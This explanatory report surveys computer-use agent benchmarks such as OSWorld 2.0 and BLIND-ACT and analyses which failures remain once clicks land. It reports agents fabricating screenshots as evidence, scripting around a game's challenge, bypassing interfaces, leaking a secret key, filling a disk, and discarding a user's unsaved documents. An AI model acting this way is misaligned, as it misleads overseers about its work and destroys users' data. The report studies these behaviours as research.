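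Direct edits can also produce output that looks right but lacks the required structure. In another task, a tutorial showed how to build an animated transition from editable objects in a presentation. GPT-5.5 identified the technique but inserted finished images of the animation, which the user could not edit. In a video-editing task, it imitated the look of a reference video without building the required editing timeline. More accurate clicking would not have prevented any of these errors, because the agent chose a method that left out part of the task.

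Li and colleagues found that 17.6% of failures in *WeaveBench* involved agents fabricating images of a program's output as evidence. Agents also failed by using the command line to bypass a required interface.

Reasoning errors also become more prominent when an agent hardly clicks. The StateAct system, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, works mainly in code and hands visual work to a separate interface agent. It used that agent in only 28 of the 108 *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks and in 1.1% of the main agent's steps. StateAct did not complete 79 of the tasks perfectly, and Yang and colleagues attributed 38 of those failures to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction.

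### Where agents cannot avoid the interface

*WeaveBench* is a stricter test because its 114 tasks require both the graphical interface and code. In one, the agent has to spot a rise in errors on a web dashboard, edit the server's settings and check the dashboard again. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks when it could use both, 3.5% with code alone and 1.8% with the interface alone. In the interface-only runs, screenshots filled the model's memory before it could finish, so that result is weak evidence of how accurately it clicks.

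Visual grounding errors still accounted for less than 4% of the 1,735 failures by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. This is the best evidence against the idea that misclicks became rare only because agents stopped using the interface. But a task can require the interface without requiring many clicks, since reading a dashboard may take only a screenshot. The breakdown could also omit misclicks in failures where another error was more prominent.

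Li and colleagues' results don't support their argument that the interface remained the limiting factor. They base it on scores being lowest in 3D work and design, the two areas that rely most on the interface. But GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% of the design tasks, its best result in any area, and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had their lowest scores outside both areas. Each area has only 10 to 18 tasks, so the differences between areas are also uncertain.

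Wang and colleagues selected 28 macOS tasks that require the graphical interface, in programs such as Clock and System Settings. GPT-5.4 completed 25 of them. It made half of its tool calls through the accessibility tree and only 22% through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so it often did not have to estimate coordinates even on these tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a better example of an agent that still works visually. Wang and colleagues gave it the same choice of methods on OSWorld, and it used screenshots, mouse and keyboard for 94% of its desktop calls. It scored 71.6%, six points more than GPT-5.4, which used the accessibility tree for 80% of its desktop calls. The models differ in other ways, but relying on the screen clearly did not prevent a good result.

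Even rare visual steps can matter. When Yang and colleagues replaced StateAct's interface agent with a weaker model, the system's partial-credit score on *OSWORLD 2.0* fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. On the shorter OSWorld tasks, it fell only from 81.9% to 81.1%. The weaker model may have planned worse as well as clicked worse. The 18.4-point drop on *OSWORLD 2.0* is also probably too large to come from the 28 tasks alone, since each would have had to lose 71 points out of 100 on average.

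Removing visual control entirely also lowered the score. Opus 4.8 scored 45.9% with only a terminal and none of StateAct's other components, compared with 54.8% when it worked from screenshots.

### How much each explanation can carry

Epoch AI's shares allow a rough ceiling for the effect of scripts. Under similar counting rules, the grounding share of failures was over 75% for GPT-4V in 2024 and about 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Suppose the 2024 misclicks were spread evenly across tasks, and agents then stopped clicking in all the tasks where scripts can help but still failed them for other reasons. The share would fall to

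0.75 × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 41%.

That would cover about four fifths of the drop. If agents stopped clicking only in tasks that need just a terminal, the share would fall to 64%, which would cover about a quarter of the drop. The real effect is probably smaller than four fifths, because scripts don't remove every click from the larger group of tasks. Also, a task that a script completes is no longer a failure, and removing it doesn't lower the share of misclicks among the remaining failures.

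Scores for agents without a coding tool also point to better use of the interface. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld results, the best score without a coding tool rose from 56.0% in July 2025 to 86.0% in August 2026. The best score with one rose from 60.8% to 90.2% over almost the same period. Both groups gained about 30 points, so access to a coding tool does not explain the gain. Some agents without a coding tool may still have typed scripts into a terminal, as Claude Sonnet 4 could have done after installing openpyxl.

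Scripts and shortcuts can't explain the results on ScreenSpot-Pro, where every answer is a click and the miss rate fell by a factor of eleven. They also can't explain the jump from 5.0% to 22.7% on OSWorld when a specialised model supplied the coordinates instead of GPT-4o.

The importance of each explanation therefore depends on the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 40 clicks per task in OSWorld-Pro and completed 78% of the tasks. If 10% of its clicks had missed and it had corrected none of them, it would have got through 40 clicks without a miss only 1.5% of the time. Better aim and better recovery must explain most of the decline in misclick errors for an agent like this. GPT-5.4 sent about two inputs per task through Wang and colleagues' screenshot-based tool. Even if both were clicks with a 10% miss rate, fewer than a fifth of its tasks would contain a miss, so clicking less could be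 enough to make misclicks a minor problem.

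## Failures that remain when clicks land

An agent can hit every control it aims at and still fail, for instance because it missed a message that changed the request. It can also do damage with actions that work as it intended. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on the revised OSWorld but 20.6% in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the best result when that benchmark appeared in June 2026. Most of the failures described in *OSWORLD 2.0* would have happened even if every click had landed.

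### Tasks that take people hours

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. Almost two thirds require at least two programs or services. XLANG Lab, which built both benchmarks, hosts its own imitations of web services such as an email inbox, an online bank and a team chat, so every agent starts from the same records. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, for missing information.

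Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task only if its final result satisfies all of them. Otherwise it can earn partial credit. Scripts check most of the checkpoints, while an AI model judges more open-ended ones, such as whether an edited image meets the requirements. The model's judgements account for 11.5% of the total score.

| Model | Several actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
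|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | No | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | No | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | No | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The partial-credit column includes completed tasks, which count as 100%. Opus 4.8 therefore earned about 43% on the tasks it did not complete. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

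Later scores look much higher partly because they count partial credit. StateAct's 61.6% and GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% should be compared with the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8%, not with 20.6%. StateAct fully completed only about 27% of the tasks. XLANG Lab warns that scores are comparable only within the same release of the benchmark.

Longer tasks were harder for agents. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and Opus 4.7 completed 20%, but neither completed any of the 17 longest, which take people more than two and a half hours.

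### Finding the obstacle that stopped an agent

The researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, such as conflicting information or a need to ask the user. A failed run does not show which difficulty caused the failure, or whether the agent even got that far. They therefore examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each difficulty in a run one of three labels:

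- *Handled*: the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- *Blocked*: the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- *Untested*: the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut past it.

These labels can differ from the score. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the picture and generated the key presses, so the researchers labelled the game's timing challenge untested. While filling in a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000, and it asked the user for a new certificate before submitting. The researchers labelled this handled, although the agent lost points because of an unrelated scoring problem.

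*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that failures cluster where agents have to recover or keep track of information that is not in front of them. The four difficulties it names are unstated information, long lists of items, conflicting sources and requirements that change during the task. The raw scores don't show this pattern. Opus 4.7 earned 45% to 53% partial credit on tasks with these difficulties, close to its overall average of 49%, and less on tasks that required following a tutorial (43%) or precise visual work (44%). The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' judgement of what blocked each run.

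A separate set of labels records what went wrong in each run. A run can have several labels, and none of them necessarily identifies the cause of failure.

| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with wrong details | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Stopped too early | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
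| Drifted from the plan or goal | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Grounding problem | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

Grounding problems were less common than wrong details or early stopping for all four models, but they still occurred. In runs this long, even a low click error rate can produce such figures. If an average Opus 4.7 run contained about 87 clicks and 0.7% of them missed at random, 46% of runs would contain at least one misclick. The real rate could be higher, because the labelling rules excluded single incidental slips.

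### Requirements that change during the task

In Task 035, the order-form task that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both got wrong, the manager changes the purchasing rules while the agent is working. One message allows an exception for a camera, and another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice these messages and work out which of its earlier decisions are now wrong. If it reads the chat only once, it can fill in every cell accurately and still submit a form that follows the old rules.

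MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it changed a row it was supposed to leave alone and missed an approval that arrived late.

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of late changes more directly. Its agents shop, look for tutorials and save places on imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, for a user who wears a camera. In 98 tasks, the user made a follow-up request either while the agent was working or after it had declared the task finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 73.5% of the tasks when the request came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterward. For GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, the rates were 89.8% and 81.6%.

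In most of the tasks DeepSeek failed this way, it found a correct new item but left the outdated one selected. Terra made the same mistake in a task about repainting. It saved a tutorial at step 4, and at step 6 the user asked for one that also covered surface preparation. Terra saved a suitable tutorial at step 11 and then only needed to remove the first one from the playlist, but it stopped at step 12 with eight steps left.

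### Plausible work with the wrong details

Task 103 requires specialist knowledge. The agent has to use an engineering drawing and a photograph to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts. In the published run, the agent read the dimensions and wrote a Python script instead of drawing the part with the mouse. It compared the result with the photograph, revised the script twice and exported the model after about 200 steps.

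An agent modeled a bracket from a drawing, and the result looked right. Most of the holes and outer dimensions were correct, but the main cylinder's diameter and a U-shaped slot were wrong, and the run earned 35% of the points. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes this kind of failure to the agent losing the connection between the features in the drawing, their dimensions and the shapes in the model. More accurate clicking would not have fixed these errors, because a script built the part.

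Poor visual localisation can still matter when an agent doesn't click. In Task 053, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out in a gameplay video. The agent looked at sample frames, estimated where the spiders were and wrote a script that drew black boxes over them. About 8.5 seconds into the video, the spider was on the left and the box was on the right. In another part, a box covered about 30% of the picture. A count of misclicks would leave out these localisation errors.

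### Submitting a form without checking it

Task 008 is an expense claim for a conference trip. The agent has to combine a written policy, email receipts, bank records and an earlier claim, then fill in a form on an old-fashioned reimbursement website. The published run took 493 steps and used five applications:

1. At step 9, the agent read the account codes for each type of expense in the policy.
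2. Around step 100, it opened two Airbnb receipts. One listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it found the employee number and cost centre in the earlier claim.
4. At step 249, it found the matching payments in the bank records.
5. At step 290, it started filling in the form, using details it had collected up to 281 steps earlier.
6. At step 492, it submitted the claim with three attachments.

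The website accepted the claim, and the agent earned 76% of the points. It had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and did not attach some of the images.

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses this task to illustrate submitting without checking and forgetting details over a long run. The final result doesn't show whether the agent forgot the rule about allowances or remembered it and entered the location carelessly. In either case, checking the form against the policy before submission could have revealed the mistake.

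Agents often keep what they have learned only in their compressed reasoning, which *OSWORLD 2.0* argues is why they lose details. Separate written notes might help, but the benchmark did not test this.

### Little effort spent on repair

To see how agents spend their effort, the researchers divided the runs into blocks of five steps and classified the activity in each. Working out what was on the screen took 15.5% of the effort, carrying out actions took 10.1%, and checking results took 9.8%. Recovery and repair together took less than 7% for every model and under 5% for Opus 4.7, or about 16 of its 318 actions per task.

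These agents left mistakes in most of their final results, so the low figure evidently reflects too few repairs rather than a lack of mistakes to repair. More than half of each model's runs also contained repeated attempts that made no progress. Trying again is often not enough, so better recovery would require agents to identify what went wrong.

Pillai and colleagues tested whether models can recognise what an action has changed, a skill that repair depends on. They recorded people doing office work on Linux and collected 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken just before and just after an action. From each pair, a model had to classify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key combination.

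The best F1 scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for text, 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for key combinations. The click score is less impressive than it looks because clicks made up 71% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "click" would have scored 0.83 on them. No model identified the exact keys in more than 46.4% of the key combinations.

A harder test gave the model three shuffled screenshots, one of which sometimes came from a different recording. The model had to restore the original order and identify any screenshot that did not belong. The best model got about 65% of these sets completely right, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 found the unrelated screenshot up to 97.1% of the time but often put the other two in the wrong order.

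Unlike the models in this test, a working agent knows which action it has just taken, which makes its job easier. For the pairs, the models also had no description of the task. Their errors are therefore not direct evidence that a working agent would fail to check a result, but they suggest that it could look at a new screenshot and still misjudge how much progress it has made.

### Accurate clicks on the wrong item

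Chen and colleagues also ran EgoUseBench with complete written instructions and no video from the user's camera. In this setting, 90.2% of the failures with an assigned cause came from choosing a product, video or place that did not fit the request, or from rejecting one that did. The agents picked page elements by number from the accessibility tree, which largely ruled out coordinate errors.

The agent correctly identified what the "Add to cart" button did but misjudged whether the product matched the request. A reviewer who saw only the final click could call this an element-selection error, because the agent pressed the button on the wrong product.

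The 90.2% figure depends heavily on which models and failures are counted. Of the 82 failures with an assigned cause, 74 involved the wrong item, and 67 of those came from two weaker models, Kimi K2.6 and qwen3.5-27b. For Terra and DeepSeek, the wrong item explained seven of 13 failures. The four models' success rates imply 130 failures in total, so 48 have no assigned cause. If none of those 48 involved the wrong item, the share would fall to 57%.

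The 90.2% excludes the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for which operating the website was still the main obstacle. This model used all 20 steps in every task, and Chen and colleagues attributed all 199 of its labelled failures in this setting to invalid actions or other problems carrying out its choices. Including these failures would reduce the share attributed to choosing the wrong item to 26%.

An agent can also pass a task without understanding the request. In one task with video, the user asked for the candy next to a blue Airheads bag, which had a different candy on each side. Terra asked which one the user meant, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek guessed. All four chose the correct candy and passed. In a wider check of 78 successful runs, the agent made its final choice in 69 while the request still had at least two plausible meanings.

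### Tasks that succeed only some of the time

An agent that has completed a task once must have been able to operate the controls it needed, but it may still fail the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its planner, ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. A single test could have suggested either success or failure on the about 42% of tasks that it completed in some runs but not others.

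The researchers then tested possible causes, mostly with three runs per task. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Small cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original instructions, up to five retries | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
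| Same, with feedback on what went wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's figure by 12 percentage points without any change to the model that chose where to click, so unclear requests must have caused some of the failures. However, the researchers wrote the clearer versions using OSWorld's checking scripts, which real users' requests would not come with. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better match with the benchmark's checks rather than a more dependable agent.

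Random variation in the models' output explained less. Removing it made two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, more reliable but made Qwen3-VL-8B less so. A plan based on the agent's earlier runs helped GPT-5, which eventually completed 65.1% of the tasks in all three runs, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that because Claude tended to use code, it made changes that the screenshots did not show, so the feedback on its runs was incomplete.

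The researchers did not count misclicks, so these experiments don't rule them out as a cause of some inconsistent results. A click near the edge of a button could land in one run and miss in the next, and cosmetic changes to the screen might also affect the agent's aim.

### Requests that an agent should question

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether agents stop when they should not continue. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, divided equally among three situations:

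- A harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. For example, the agent has to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- The request is ambiguous. The user wants to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and one deletes all the files.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

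On average, the nine models decided to take the undesired action in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The first figure measures what the agents intended, not how often they caused harm. Shayegani and colleagues used trial runs to refine the tasks until the tasks reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

Limited ability can make an agent look safe. Llama-3.2-11B intended the undesired action in 88.8% of the tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 intended it in fewer tasks (63.3%) but completed it in more (38.9%). Improving an agent's clicking without improving its judgement could therefore lead it to carry out more of its bad decisions.

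Telling the agents to consider safety and context reduced the average rate of bad intentions to 65.2%, and telling them to reflect before each action reduced it to 61.4%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so the results do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 would behave this way. Shayegani and colleagues also limited the agents to 15 steps, and the agents might have carried out more of their intentions in longer runs.

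### Side effects compared with misclicks

OSWorld 2.0 checks some tasks for damage that the main score ignores, such as exposed passwords, corrupted documents and changed security settings. In Task 026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It dismissed a file of login details as irrelevant, then read a program that contained a secret access key. More than 300 steps later, it uploaded that program and confirmed that the file had arrived. It received full marks for the task even though the upload leaked the key.

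Another agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files, which filled the disk. *OSWORLD 2.0* does not report how often agents failed these checks.

GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of its 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 45. These bypasses included changing system settings, force-closing programs and sending commands directly to a website's server. Some removed a protection that the interface provided, though not every case was harmful.

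In one case, GPT-5.5 was working on a presentation when LibreOffice became unstable. The agent repeatedly used a command that closes every open LibreOffice document, including any the user might have been editing. The program then offered to recover the files, but the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice when prompted.

A confirmation window protects well against misclicks, because a second mistake would have to follow the first. If 2% of clicks miss and the misses are independent, two consecutive clicks both miss once in 2,500 times, and even then they would have to land on the wrong buttons. The window protects much less against an agent that has decided to discard files, because both clicks can land where the agent wants them.

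A misclick can also do serious harm, for example by sending an unfinished email or deleting a record without a warning. But the next screenshot will often differ from what the agent expected, which gives the agent a chance to notice the error. In the GitLab task, the screen matched the agent's expectations, and the uploaded file containing the key counted as proof of success. To catch that mistake, the agent would have needed to check the file for secrets before uploading it.
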